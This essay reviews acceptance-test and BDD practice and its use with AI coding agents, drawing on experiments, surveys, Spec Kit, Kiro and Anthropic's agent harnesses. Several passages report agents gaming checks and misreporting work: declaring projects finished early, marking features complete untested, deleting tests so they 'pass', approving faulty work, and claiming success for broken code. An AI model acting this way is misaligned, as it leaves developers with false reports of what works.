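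If the shop's team used Spec Kit, somebody would type a sentence or two about free delivery, and the agent would expand it into a specification. The *Feature Specification* template tells the agent to write "NEEDS CLARIFICATION" where a requirement is unclear, much as the three amigos would write a red card. According to GitHub's *Quick Start Guide*, an optional command then has the agent ask about the gaps and add the answers to the specification. Later commands have the agent write a plan and a task list, check the documents for contradictions, write the code, and compare it with the specification.

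Spec Kit puts acceptance criteria in its first document as Given-When-Then lines. Cucumber matches scenarios to step definitions, but no tool does this for Spec Kit's lines, so somebody, usually the agent, has to turn them into tests. The task list template, in the copy Mintlify hosts, makes tests optional, so a team can follow Spec Kit's process and finish without ever running the scenarios.

In Kiro's notation, the delivery rule would read "WHEN a customer pays $50 or more for the goods THE SYSTEM SHALL charge nothing for delivery". This gives no example scenarios, so whoever writes the tests has to choose which baskets to test.

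### One pass or one feature at a time?

Critics compare these tools to "waterfall" projects, in which a team finishes each stage for the whole product before starting the next. Microsoft's introduction to Spec Kit rejects the comparison and describes specifications as documents that change along with the code. In GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), a developer changes course by updating the specification, regenerating the plan and letting the agent do the rest. Similarly, when a user edits the requirements in Kiro, Kiro updates the design.

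Both tools run their process once per feature, so neither requires a specification of the whole product. But the user decides how big a feature is. The example in GitHub's guide is Taskify, a team productivity application with projects, comments, five users and a four-column board. The user describes all of it in one command and later runs the building command once "to build everything", or one phase at a time if the feature is large.

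The templates encourage smaller steps. Each user story must be useful and testable by itself. The task list starts with the foundation that all the stories share, such as the database and login system, and then gives each story its own phase with a checkpoint. An earlier edition of GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* advised people with complex projects to build the core and check that it works before adding features, to avoid overloading the agent with text.

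A careful user can build in slices with Spec Kit. Unlike in BDD, though, the scenarios for the second and third stories already exist when the first story runs. If the team learns something from the first story, it has to revise the specification, the plan and the task list. It will probably do this for a large surprise, but may not for a small one. Kiro's Quick Spec option also removes the approval steps between documents, and Kiro recommends it for features that the user understands well.

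The documents also go out of date. On the Microsoft strategist's main project, agents updated the design documents until these no longer matched the original specifications, and other agents then read both. The team moved each capability into its own entry in a task tracker, with its own acceptance criteria, which is close to working in slices. Agarwal and colleagues heard something similar from 21 practitioners, eight of whom make such tools. The practitioners used specifications mostly for new features, and reported that agents behaved more reliably but planning and review took more work. Many put implementation details in their specifications, which may help the agent but makes the document go stale faster. All of this evidence is self-reported.

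A written plan does not guarantee a sound architecture either. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, note that in large repositories, agents working from specifications still violate the architecture and call functions that do not exist. They added steps that make the agent read the relevant code before each stage, and quality, as scored by a language model, rose by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. *From Prompt to Process* (2026), which compares six toolkits, including OpenSpec and the BMAD Method, describes Spec Kit's greatest weakness as its dependence on the agent interpreting the documents well.

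Piskala distinguishes teams that stop maintaining a specification once the code exists from teams that keep it up to date alongside the code. In a more radical approach, people edit only the specification, and a machine regenerates the code after each change. A wrong guess about architecture would then matter much less, because nobody would have to rework old code by hand. Piskala considers this approach practical only in fields where people already trust the generator, such as software for cars.

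### Do cheap agents remove the need for slices?

If an agent can build the whole shop in an afternoon and rebuild it tomorrow, a wrong scenario wastes very little. The team could specify everything, look at the result and start again. Fast rebuilding also gives the team a way to test the specification. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) suggests giving the same text to two agents and comparing the programs they write. If one program charges for delivery on a $50 basket and the other doesn't, the text is ambiguous. The method misses any assumption that both agents make, such as calculating delivery before applying the voucher.

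The opposite argument is that agents reduce the work each slice takes. They can draft scenarios, write step definitions and run the regression suite, so a team can work in smaller slices than before.

Both arguments depend on what people spend their time on, as a simple model illustrates. Suppose the shop needs 40 rules and the team will misunderstand ten of them. Every slice takes *k* hours of overhead for conversation and review, whatever its size. Each misunderstanding spoils the slice that contains it, and redoing each rule in that slice takes *b* hours. With *n* rules in a slice, the overhead is 40*k*/*n* hours and the rework is 10*bn* hours. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at *n* = √(4*k*/*b*). The numbers in the table are invented.

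| | Overhead per slice (*k*) | Time to redo a rule (*b*) | Cheapest slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write the code | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 rules |
| An agent rewrites the code and nobody checks it again | 1 hour | 0.01 hours | 20 rules |
| An agent rewrites the code and a person checks each rule for 15 minutes | 1 hour | 0.26 hours | about 4 rules |
| The agent also cuts the overhead to 15 minutes | 0.25 hours | 0.26 hours | about 2 rules |

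Slices become unnecessary only if nearly all the work caused by a mistake was writing code. Once a person has to look at the rebuilt software, most of the saving disappears. Slices take less work if agents can handle most of the overhead, but the owner still has to decide what the shop should do.

The evidence suggests that checking now takes up much of people's time. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which a 98 percent rise in merged code changes came with a 91 percent rise in review time, while the organizations delivered software no better than before. This is a correlation, and not all of those developers were working from specifications. Weber and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a project in which checking took Weber about as little effort as it can take anyone, yet still limited the pace of the work.

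Eisele's *Why AI Coding Agents Still Need Clear Specs*, republished by O'Reilly, argues against loose prompts because a developer who writes a vague request saves effort at the start but then has to judge every output in person. Writing a complete formal specification takes more effort at the start, but tests can then check the output. Eisele expects total effort to follow a U-shaped curve as specifications become more formal, lowest around good acceptance criteria or BDD scenarios. He offers no data for the curve, and he may underestimate the work that remains after the tests pass. Four features of Weber's grading tool passed every automated test but failed in use, because the tests had replaced the browser and the language model with stand-ins.

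Eisele points out that somebody has to check the specification itself, a task that advocates of specifications often leave out. The specification may contradict itself, omit what happens when an outside service fails, or say something other than what its author meant. He suggests having one agent draft it and another look for flaws, with a person approving the result. He recommends more specification for routine data handling and for systems in which several agents pass work to each other, and less for exploratory work.

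His curve measures how precise a specification is, not how much of the product it covers. A team can write very precise scenarios for a single slice or a vague document about the whole shop. Eisele's argument supports precision, and he also wants shorter feedback loops because agents can produce "a lot of convincing wrongness very quickly".

The table also leaves out learning, since it treats the ten misunderstandings as separate. An owner who sees the first slice and explains that the $50 is before tax may prevent several later mistakes. That favors small slices, but only if the owner looks at each one before the agent starts the next. An agent that finishes a slice every few minutes will either wait for the owner or continue without feedback.

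## What do studies of human teams show?

Supporters of ATDD and BDD say these methods help customers and programmers understand each other better, reduce defects, and produce scenarios that remain useful as documentation. Researchers have tested the first claim in controlled experiments, mostly small ones with students. Evidence about professional teams comes mainly from surveys, interviews and case studies, and much of it concerns the effort of keeping scenarios up to date.

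### Do examples help people understand a requirement?

The most informative experiments used Fit tables, Cunningham's format for writing tests as rows of inputs and expected results. In *Talking Tests* (2007), Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues gave 15 master's students in Trento six written requirements for a library system, with one question about each. The researchers wrote ambiguities into the text, modeled on ones that had caused trouble in an earlier program. Each student received both the text and Fit tables for three requirements, and only the text for the other three. The students worked alone on paper, so they couldn't run the tables.

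In one requirement, the library's program calculates a membership number by adding the day, month and year of the member's birth and subtracting the number of letters in the member's name. If another member already has that number, the program subtracts 1. The students had to work out the number for Tino D'amico, born on 5 April '93. The requirement doesn't specify whether the year counts as 93 or 1993, or whether the apostrophe counts as a letter. Six of the eight students with a table got the correct answer, 1991, and none of the seven without one did.

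The apostrophe does not change the answer. Without it the calculation gives 1992, but another member in the question already has that number, so the program subtracts 1 and still gets 1991. A student could have misunderstood that part of the rule and still answered correctly, just as a program can pass a scenario without following the rule behind it.

The table shows how many students answered each question correctly.

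| Question | With Fit tables | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 7 |
| 2 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 8 |
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 2 of 7 |
| 4 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| 5 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 7 |
| 6 | 3 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 27 of 45 | 8 of 45 |

The overall difference is large, and the researchers calculated a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 that chance alone would produce it. That probability is too low, because the calculation treats the 90 answers as independent when only 15 people gave them. When the questions are tested separately, the difference is statistically significant only for questions 1, 3 and 4. Students with tables took about 35 seconds longer per question, which could easily be chance.

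People predictably answer better when a table fills a gap in the text. This is the benefit supporters of examples claim, since they say that ordinary requirements have such gaps and that an example exposes or fills them. The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit for a working team, because a programmer who noticed the ambiguity could ask the customer, and the students couldn't.

### Do examples help people write correct code?

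In *The Use of Executable FIT Tables to support Maintenance and Evolution Tasks*, Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues (2008) had 13 master's students each change two small Java programs, one for selling coffee and one for recording exam results. The students had two hours for four tasks on each program. For one program they received written change requests and Fit tables they could run, and for the other only the written requests.

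One request for the coffee program shows why a table might help. Employees who buy fewer than five bags get no discount, and those who buy five to ten get a discount of one euro if the drink is not seasonal. The request doesn't specify what happens when somebody buys twelve, which a single row in a table would settle.

The researchers scored the finished programs with a separate set of tests, written by someone who had not written the Fit tables. Programs by students with Fit tables passed about 60 percent of these tests, and the others passed a little over 40 percent. The students with tables had been told to make the tables pass, so their advantage extended beyond the visible tests they were working toward.

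The researchers reported a probability of 0.03 that a difference like this would arise by chance, using a one-sided test, which considers only the possibility that the tables help. A test that also allowed for harm would give about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The tables had no consistent effect on time. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of reading the examples from that of running them, since students with tables could do both.

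The same group ran further experiments. In *Using acceptance tests as a support for clarifying requirements*, Ricca, Ceccato and Tonella report that students in Trento and Turin again understood requirements better with Fit tables, without significant extra effort. In *Are Fit tables really talking?*, Ricca, Di Penta and colleagues report three experiments in which the tables made code changes more correct, though how much depended heavily on the developers' experience.

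*Guidelines on the use of Fit tables in software maintenance tasks* (Ricca, 2008) draws lessons from eight of the group's experiments. The tables' benefits were greater for more experienced developers and for more complex requirements, and smaller for web applications and for programmers who worked in pairs. The result for experienced developers partly answers the usual objection to experiments on students, that professionals wouldn't need the help. Pairs may benefit less because a partner catches some of the misreadings that a table would otherwise prevent.

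Unlike these experiments, which concern the people who read the examples, *Executable Acceptance Tests for Communicating Business Requirements* (Melnik, Maurer and Chiasson, 2006) studied the people who write them. It found that customers could state and check requirements with executable tests when they worked with an IT professional, but that an average customer might find the technique hard to learn. According to Adzic's *who should write acceptance tests* (2007), participants at a 2007 workshop in London found that tests became too technical when developers wrote them alone. Adzic thought that having customers write them directly might be "a step too far". Both findings support writing the examples together, although neither source tested this against the alternatives in an experiment.

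### Is it the small steps or the order?

Researchers have studied TDD much more than acceptance tests. TDD combines two habits, writing the test first and working in very small steps, so a study that finds a benefit may not show which one caused it.

Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016), in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, tried to separate them. They observed 39 professional developers from a security company and an online entertainment company during five-day training workshops. The developers wrote programs to steer a vehicle around a grid and keep score for a bowling game, and added features to an existing program that recommends concerts. The researchers asked them to write each test before the code in some sessions and just after it in others.

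A plug-in logged every edit and test run and divided the work into cycles, each ending when all the tests passed. For each developer and task, the researchers measured how long a typical cycle lasted, how much the cycles varied in length, what share of cycles began with a test, and what share were spent tidying the code. They then scored each program with their own acceptance tests and looked for measures that correlated with high scores across 82 usable observations.

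The share of cycles that began with a test had no detectable relation to quality, but shorter cycles were associated with better programs. In the statistical model, cutting the typical cycle from about 50 minutes to 8 corresponded to a gain of about 14 points on a 100-point quality scale, and further shortening added little. Keeping cycles consistent in length also seemed to help, though this is less certain. More refactoring was associated with lower quality, perhaps because developers added untested new code while refactoring.

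The study supports small steps only weakly. The model explained about 12 percent of the variation in quality, and the researchers did not assign cycle lengths. Since a cycle ended only when the tests passed, getting stuck on faulty code would have lengthened it. Short cycles may therefore partly reflect good work rather than cause it. The study also provides little evidence about strict test-first work, because developers wrote the test first in only about a third of cycles on average.

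Reviews of earlier TDD research are also inconclusive. Fucci and colleagues describe a review of 32 studies that found a moderate improvement in quality, though the improvement was weaker among the most rigorous studies. Another review, of 41 studies, found an improvement only among the high-quality ones. A third, of 27 studies, found a small improvement over waterfall projects, but in its academic studies TDD did worse than writing tests just after each small piece of code.

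How much of this applies to acceptance tests depends on the size and purpose of the step. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 19th International Overture Workshop* (2021) notes that the changes programmers test in TDD are usually much smaller than a user story, whereas BDD works at the level of the story. The median cycle in Fucci's data lasted a little over four minutes, while building free delivery at the shop might take a day or two. The finding gives some reason to prefer small steps in general, but it doesn't show whether a two-day slice is better than a two-week one.

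The result about order applies even less. A programmer who writes `delivery_charge(40) == 5` before the code has usually settled the rule already, whereas a team that writes a scenario first may discover that nobody has, for instance because the owner hasn't said whether the $50 applies before or after a voucher. The researchers wrote all the user stories before the workshops and didn't change them. They acknowledge that writing tests first could help people find and correct mistakes in unclear or changing requirements, and that their study couldn't detect this benefit.

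The two kinds of test also find different faults. Adzic recommends using both, because in his experience acceptance tests are enough to drive development at a good pace but rarely check unusual cases or the supporting parts of the code.

### What does a suite of scenarios cost to maintain?

*Bridging Behavior and Implementation* (2026) summarizes a survey by Binamungu and colleagues of 75 BDD practitioners in 26 countries. Practitioners valued scenarios for describing requirements in business terms and for helping later developers understand what the code was meant to do. But as suites grew, people found the specifications harder to locate, understand and update, and the suites could also contain duplicates and slow tests. Other developers reported that BDD takes time to learn, is difficult to apply correctly and makes development slower and more expensive.

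These answers come from people who practice BDD. Teams that tried it and gave it up are less likely to answer such a survey, so the results may overstate its benefits. The complaints are harder to dismiss because they come from people who still use the method.

Suppose the online shop has 300 scenarios after a year. One writer typed "the customer checks out", another "the shopper places the order" and a third "the buyer pays". Each wording needed its own step definition, so three definitions now do the same thing. When the shop starts to require a delivery address at checkout, somebody has to find and change all three. Any they miss will fail in every scenario that uses it, even though the shop works correctly. If each scenario also operates a real browser for ten seconds, the full suite takes 50 minutes, and programmers will stop running it after every small change.

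Research on working suites has found much the same problems. *Given, When, Then, Again* (2026) cites a literature review and a field study that both report duplicated setup steps, checks that break too easily and unclear boundaries between scenarios. It also cites two industrial cases in which dealing with such problems accounted for most of the ongoing cost. Teams can reduce this burden by merging repeated steps, but studies in industry have found that finding the steps worth merging takes the most effort.

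Islam (2024), in *On the Real World Practice of Behaviour Driven Development*, introduced BDD at an avionics company, where precise requirements matter more than usual. He took part in the work, revised the approach over four rounds, and interviewed the staff. It was difficult to write tests before code, to choose how much detail a scenario should include, and to persuade developers and the customer to use the method. Gherkin couldn't arrange features in a hierarchy, trace them to other requirements, or describe simultaneous events. A study of one company can't show how common these problems are, and a shop would have little need for some of the missing features. Islam also examined Gherkin files in open-source projects on GitHub and found repeated steps and scenarios that checked several things at once.

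Any detailed specification has some of these drawbacks. The specifications that developers now write for coding agents need similar upkeep, and Agarwal and colleagues found that they are also hard to trace to the code that satisfies them.

### Is the value in the conversation or the automation?

James Shore's textbook *The Art of Agile Development* explains how to automate customer tests, but in a later note to readers of the online edition, he advises them to ignore that section. He had found that automating customers' examples with tools such as Fit caused "unacceptable maintenance burdens". He still recommends that customers and programmers describe a feature together, work through examples and then build it.

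BDD's advocates have a different complaint, that teams adopt the tool but skip the conversation. Hellesøy, who created Cucumber, objected to people treating it as a testing tool. Rathnayake and colleagues give an example of BDD practice in which the quality assurance lead works out the scenario alone. That team still has to write and maintain scenarios, but the product owner sees the examples only after someone else has chosen them. The same paper lists some reasons why this happens. Working together means changing how separate departments cooperate, and few people know both the business and the technology well enough to write good scenarios.

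Shore and Hellesøy therefore agree about the conversation but disagree about whether to automate the examples that come out of it. The 2007 Fit experiment supports Shore's view that examples are useful without automation, because the tables helped even though nobody could run them. But the students had no conversation about the examples, which somebody else had chosen and given to them with the text, so the experiment gives no reason to think that examples work better when people write them together.

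The evidence that the conversation itself helps is weaker. In *Bridging Behavior and Implementation*, researchers interviewed 42 members of agile teams and found that BDD could improve collaboration and reduce ambiguity in requirements. These findings are based on people's impressions of their own teams, and they can't rule out that starting to meet regularly with the customer would improve communication whatever form the notes take.

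Defenders of automation can reply that an unautomated example goes out of date without anyone noticing. If the shop raised its threshold to $75, the automated $60 scenario would fail, but the same example on a card would look as valid as before. Automation also spares people from checking 300 scenarios by hand after every change.

A team can compromise by discussing many examples, automating the few whose failure would matter most, and running most of those against the checkout code instead of through a browser. This would probably remove much of the burden that Shore describes while still warning the team when an important rule breaks. None of these studies compares teams that automate their examples with similar teams that only discuss them, so the case for this compromise rests on reasoning and practitioners' experience.

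### How strong is the evidence for each benefit?

The best-supported claim is that programmers understand a requirement better when they read concrete examples than when they have only the text. Several experiments support this, and the difference in the 2007 experiment was large. The evidence is still modest, because the experiments used small groups and simple programs and came from one circle of researchers. They also tested Fit tables, so applying their results to Given-When-Then scenarios is an assumption, though a reasonable one because both formats state an input and an expected result.

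The 2008 experiment is the best evidence for fewer defects, since it scored finished code with separate tests. It is a single experiment with 13 students, although the group's later work also found improved correctness. Comparisons of whole development processes are rare. *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (2019) cites one study of 22 developers, in which BDD raised quality by 2 percent over TDD and by 5 percent over ordinary iterative testing. With so few people, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

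Advocates often cite much larger gains. PMI's *Acceptance test-driven development* describes a team whose rework fell from 60 to 20 percent of its time. That left 80 percent for new features instead of 40, so productivity doubled. But the case had no comparison team, and people are more likely to publish successes than failures. Teams that adopt ATDD also often change their staff, tools or management at about the same time.

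Of the claimed benefits, lasting documentation has the weakest support. Practitioners report that scenarios help later developers, but also that large suites are difficult to search, understand and keep current. Automated scenarios give a warning when they go out of date, but a developer still has to find the right one among several hundred and trust its step definitions. Islam cites an industry survey in which 19 percent of respondents used BDD, so most teams that might have tested this benefit over several years have not tried to.

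## How are scenarios used to direct coding agents?

A coding agent can use a scenario much as a programmer does. It runs the scenario, sees it fail, and writes code until it passes. Working practices differ mainly in how much of this a person sees. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article on Martin Fowler's website from the consultancy Thoughtworks, distinguishes three arrangements:

- A person writes the scenarios, in plain language, as Given-When-Then or directly in code. The agent writes software that passes them, sometimes after turning them into runnable tests.
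- The agent writes a failing test, and a person checks that it tests the wanted behavior. Only then does the agent write the code.
- The agent works alone. It writes each test, confirms that it fails, writes the code and confirms that the test passes.

In the shop's voucher slice, the product owner's example doesn't mention delivery. If the owner writes the scenarios, the agent builds from that example. If a person reviews each failing test, they read "the customer pays $45 for the goods" before any code exists and may ask about the delivery charge. An agent working alone might also think of delivery, but if it doesn't, nobody can catch the omission until the slice is finished.

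According to the article, most people who use TDD with agents currently leave the agent to work alone. This weakens the evidence from a failing test. The shop's programmer could tell that a scenario that stopped because `Basket` was missing had not yet failed in a useful way. If an agent writes the test, runs it and reports that it failed, a person learns only that it failed, not whether it failed for the right reason.

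### An experiment on agents that work alone

The article reports a small experiment that compares agents told to follow TDD by themselves with agents given no such instruction. It doesn't compare the three arrangements. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs for a small, a medium and a large task, all new pieces of business logic. Each of the five batches had two programs written with TDD and two without. A stronger model, Opus 4.8, then ranked the programs without knowing which ones were written with TDD.

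In the small and medium tasks, the programs written without TDD usually took the top two places. A TDD program came first once, after the experimenter had strengthened the instructions on design and refactoring, but the other program written with those instructions came last. In the large task, the programs written without TDD came first and last. The experimenter also used mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program and counts how many its tests catch. In one round, the tests caught 84 and 90 percent of the faults in the programs written without TDD, and 81 and 77 percent in the TDD programs.

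TDD used about three times as many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) on the medium task and more than eight times as many on the small one. The difference in price would be smaller, because these totals include text that the agent reread, which providers charge less for.

When Opus reviewed the session records, it found that agents without TDD had designed the whole program before writing any of it. Agents with TDD tended to keep the structure their first test led them to. If an agent didn't think of a test for some behavior, it didn't build that behavior.

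One of the TDD programs added a headcount to a total in dollars, and one of its tests checked for that result. Another program, written without TDD, had a similar error, so the workflow probably didn't cause it. But a person reviewing that test would have had a good chance of noticing the mistake.

The sample was tiny, the judge was a language model that chose most of its own criteria, and none of the agents followed TDD perfectly. Even so, the writer has stopped asking agents to write tests first. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about agents, recommends asking for tests first and calls "Use red/green TDD" a "pleasingly succinct way to get better results out of a coding agent". The experiment is evidence only about the order and size of the steps, not about whether agents need tests, because every agent had to write tests covering at least 80 percent of its code.

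### Workflows in which a person approves the scenarios

In the simplest workflow, a person writes the scenarios in plain-text feature files, and an agent writes the code. The agent may run the feature files but not edit them. When a scenario fails, the person can give the agent the failure message and repeat the business requirement.

At the shop, the agent would start with the voucher scenario and would not be allowed to change it. It would write the code for adding a voucher and then the code for the reduced price, which is a small enough change for a person to read.

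Repeating the requirement alongside the failure message gives the agent more to work from. An agent that sees only "Expected 45, got 60" could pass the test by returning 45. If the message also includes the rule that a voucher reduces the price of the goods, the agent has a reason to subtract, though hard-coding 45 would still pass. Forbidding the agent to edit the scenarios also has limits. If the agent writes the step definitions, it can leave out an `assert` without changing the Gherkin.

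Robert C. Martin, who once proposed counting states and events to check whether a set of scenarios was complete, has moved more of the work to agents. He publishes his method as unclebob, in *SwarmForge*, a set of scripts that run several agents side by side, each with its own role and its own copy of the code. The workflow for a moderate project has four roles:

1. The specifier turns a person's request into Gherkin scenarios and asks for approval.
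2. The coder builds the approved slices with TDD, unit tests and generated acceptance tests.
3. The refactorer tidies the code without changing its behavior and improves test coverage.
4. The architect reviews the overall structure, uses mutation testing to find weak tests, and reports that the work is complete.

The work then returns to the specifier for the next request. The larger, six-role version adds a QA agent that tests the finished program through its user interface, following procedures that the specifier wrote at the start. The smallest version has only a coder and a cleaner. Martin recommends it for small tasks that don't justify "the overhead of Gherkin and acceptance testing", so he still considers scenarios extra work even when agents write them.

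Approving a scenario requires less of a person than taking part in a three amigos meeting. The shop's owner could approve a well-worded voucher scenario in ten seconds without noticing the missing delivery charge. Test Double's *Three Amigos with AI* addresses this problem. Its writer observes that tests usually come from one developer's interpretation of a plan, and that unusual cases get lost in that interpretation. Before any code exists, the writer prepares two design documents and works out the acceptance criteria from both in a structured conversation.

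Some developers have removed the step definitions. In *Making Claude Code Run Its Own Acceptance Tests* (2025), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads the Gherkin and carries out the steps itself, as a human tester would. This takes less code, and a step can't pass because somebody forgot an `assert`. But an agent interprets each line afresh on every run, so it might miss a wrong delivery charge that it would catch on another run, whereas a step definition checks the charge the same way every time.

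### Feature lists and contracts at Anthropic

AI laboratories face a related problem when they leave agents to work for hours. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes attempts to have Claude build a copy of the claude.ai chat website. (A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and files.) The work took many sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. Some agents tried to build everything at once and filled their context window, the limited text a model can work with, halfway through a feature. Others, later in the project, saw that much of it was already built and declared it finished.

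Anthropic's remedy was to have a first agent expand the user's request into a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing. In the same format, the shop's $60 scenario would look like this:

```json
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "Delivery is free on a large order",
  "steps": [
    "Add goods worth $60 to the basket",
    "Check out",
    "Verify that the delivery charge is $0"
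  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Each later session reads a progress log, chooses one failing feature, builds it, tests it and records the result for the next session. According to Seven Mental's notes on the post, the agent may change only the "passes" field and may not delete or rewrite the descriptions.

This is close to ATDD. The agent has a checkable statement of each behavior before building it, every item starts as a failure, and the work proceeds one item at a time. The shop's programmers would recognize the format, but no tool runs the items to determine whether they pass, as Cucumber does with scenarios. Instead, the agent changes `false` to `true` when it considers the feature finished. A summary of the same post, also called *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, notes that agents often marked features as complete without testing them from end to end. Anthropic therefore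 had its agents operate the application in a browser before changing the field.

The rule against editing is only an instruction. Anthropic chose JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary formatted text, but the format doesn't prevent overwriting, as notes on a later conference talk point out (AI Engineer, 2026).

The list is also written without any discussion with users. An agent writes all 200 items at the start from a short request. The agents then build in slices, but nobody is due to revise item 150 after seeing item 10.

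A later Anthropic post, from March 2026, comes closer to specifying one slice at a time. It describes a planner that expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, a generator that writes the code, and an evaluator that tests it. The planner leaves out technical detail because a mistake there would spread into everything built from it. Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to check it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract" that defines what "done" means. The generator writes code only after they agree.

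In one test, the task was to build a program for making simple video games. The planner proposed 16 features spread over ten sprints. The contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria, all for the level editor. The evaluator clicked through the running program with Playwright, a tool that operates a web browser. A sprint failed if it scored below a threshold on any of several measures.

Without this arrangement, a single agent given the same request produced a program that looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. Games in the version built under contracts could be played, but that version cost over 20 times as much. This is one comparison, judged by the system's designer. The evaluator also needed several rounds of adjustment before it was useful, because in early runs it found real faults, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work.

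A sprint contract follows the central practice of ATDD, agreeing on an acceptance test before writing the code, but both parties are language models and no customer takes part. The finished game maker had no instructions telling users that they had to create characters before they could fill a level, and one of its levels had a wall too high to jump over. A person who makes games might have raised the first problem when discussing the slice. The contracts could cover only what the planner had written and the evaluator had chosen to check.

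When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the designer dropped the sprints, because the new model could work coherently for over two hours without them. The designer kept the planner and had the evaluator test mainly at the end. The evaluator still found serious gaps. In a music production program built in about four hours for $124, users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the recording button didn't record anything.

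The sprints were meant to keep the model on track, so a better model made them unnecessary. Human teams also work in slices so that the customer can see a result and change the next request. That reason still holds with a better model, but it never applied to these sprints because the agents didn't stop to ask anyone.

Anthropic's everyday development relies on many other kinds of checks. Willison quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that production code by Claude should meet a higher standard than code written by a person. Cherny's list of checks includes many tests, end-to-end tests run by Claude, automated reviews and daily fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs to see whether it breaks.

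### Beck, Martin, Farley and North on agents

The people who shaped these practices agree that agents need fast, automated checks, but they disagree about which tasks a person can stop doing once those checks exist.

In a 2025 interview, Kent Beck called TDD a "superpower" for working with agents. Tests reveal when agents break features that used to work. According to The Pixel Pioneers' *TDD, AI agents and coding with Kent Beck* (2025), he had trouble stopping agents from deleting tests to make them "pass". In *Augmented Coding*, Beck describes building a data storage library with an agent. He made it follow TDD, watched for design problems, and rejected disabled tests and features he hadn't asked for. He made the architectural decisions and left most of the typing to the agent.

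Beck has since become gloomier. *Worth Reading* (2026) quotes his essay "Genie Tarpit" on agents that claim success "even though the code doesn't work at all", a problem he says "nobody knows" how to fix. His larger worry, described in the summaries in *Essays by Kent Beck*, is that agents deliver working features while making the program harder to change. The summaries also distinguish a "Finish Line Game", in which a team aims for one outcome and stops, from a "Compounding Game", in which each piece of work has to support the next. Beck thinks most spec-driven development assumes the first. A scenario can't detect this damage, because the tenth feature can pass its scenario while making the eleventh twice as hard to build.

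Martin is willing to stop reading the code that AI writes. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes him comparing it to compiler output, which programmers rarely inspect. He says he has learned to trust, "within limits, the output of a properly constrained AI". The constraints include Gherkin scenarios, unit tests and mutation testing. The Claude Code plugin *atdd*, by swingerman, packages a similar approach for other developers.

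The comparison with a compiler holds only in part, because source code already determines what the program does for every input, while the shop's scenarios leave many delivery policies possible and the agent chooses among them. Martin's unit tests and mutation testing narrow that choice, but when an agent writes the unit tests, they reflect its reading of the rule, and the only check on that reading is the scenarios a person approved. Martin relies on the refactorer and architect agents to keep the code maintainable. This is his plainest disagreement with Beck, who doubts that agents will keep code easy to change.

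Dave Farley, a software engineer known for his work on continuous delivery, also wants people to work mainly on specifications. XP Unconf's *Testing, Quality, and the Thinking Problem* (2025) reports a keynote in which he proposed acceptance tests as a new kind of programming language. The top layer of his design describes behavior in business terms, and a "protocol driver" below it translates each statement into actions on the software. The same test can run against the code directly or through a browser, depending on the driver. Gherkin and step definitions are separated in the same way, but less strictly.

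In a later talk, Farley argued that natural language alone isn't a good enough specification. According to *A Ticket Template for AI-Generated Code* (2026), he wants teams to keep behavior as executable examples under version control and to check the software with inputs the AI never saw. The second recommendation suggests he doesn't think the visible examples are enough. The same page reports a talk by Matteo Vaccari, who found that tests written by AI tend to check how the code works rather than what it does. Vaccari recommends testing only results that someone outside the program can observe. Reqnroll's manual gives the same advice about Then lines.

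*Spec-Driven Dev Is Back. But Not How You Think*, by the conference organizer GOTO, summarizes a conversation between Adzic and Dan North, now Daniel Terhorst-North. Both consider it hopeless to turn a specification into a product in one shot. They compare the attempt to earlier tools that promised to generate programs from diagrams, which sold well to large companies but disappointed in practice. They favor short feedback loops, in which agents handle the more predictable parts and people remain responsible for domain knowledge, architecture and whether the software does the right thing. North finds agents most useful for small improvements that never reach the top of a team's list, and less useful for core business code, which agents also write in Martin's workflow.

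Adzic proposes automated checks for rules that apply to all the code. The checks would run on every change, whether a person or an agent made it, and their error messages would explain how to fix the problem. Many developers instead write such rules in a text file for the agent and hope that it follows them.

### What becomes cheap and what doesn't

An agent can search the online shop's 300 scenarios, merge the three step definitions that do the same thing and rerun everything while the programmer does something else. Willison argues that the time it takes to write and rewrite tests is no longer an excuse for not having them, because an agent does that work in minutes. If this is right, Shore's objection that the upkeep of automated customer tests was unacceptable is much weaker.

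The computer time costs money, as TDD and sprint contracts show. But the music program cost $124, which would pay for perhaps an hour or two of a programmer's time. Most teams are limited less by computer time than by the attention of someone who knows what the software should do.

In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt analyzed the writings of four prominent programmers who used agents early, in 2025, and then surveyed a wider group in 2026. In the 2025 accounts, agents could draft specifications or suggest alternatives, but people decided on the purpose, the architecture and the criteria for success. By 2026, agents were involved in much more of the work, but the developers still held people accountable for it. The four early users were exceptionally skilled, so their habits may not be typical.

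Suppose, for illustration, that writing and automating a scenario by hand takes 30 minutes, and reading it carefully enough to catch a mistake takes two minutes. For 300 scenarios, a team spends 150 hours writing and 10 hours reading, so reading is about 6 percent of the work. If an agent does the writing, those 10 hours of reading are nearly all the work left for people. The effort of writing by hand also limited the size of the suite. An agent can produce 3,000 scenarios as easily as 300, so a team may be tempted to generate that many, even though it is unlikely to spend the 100 hours needed to read them.

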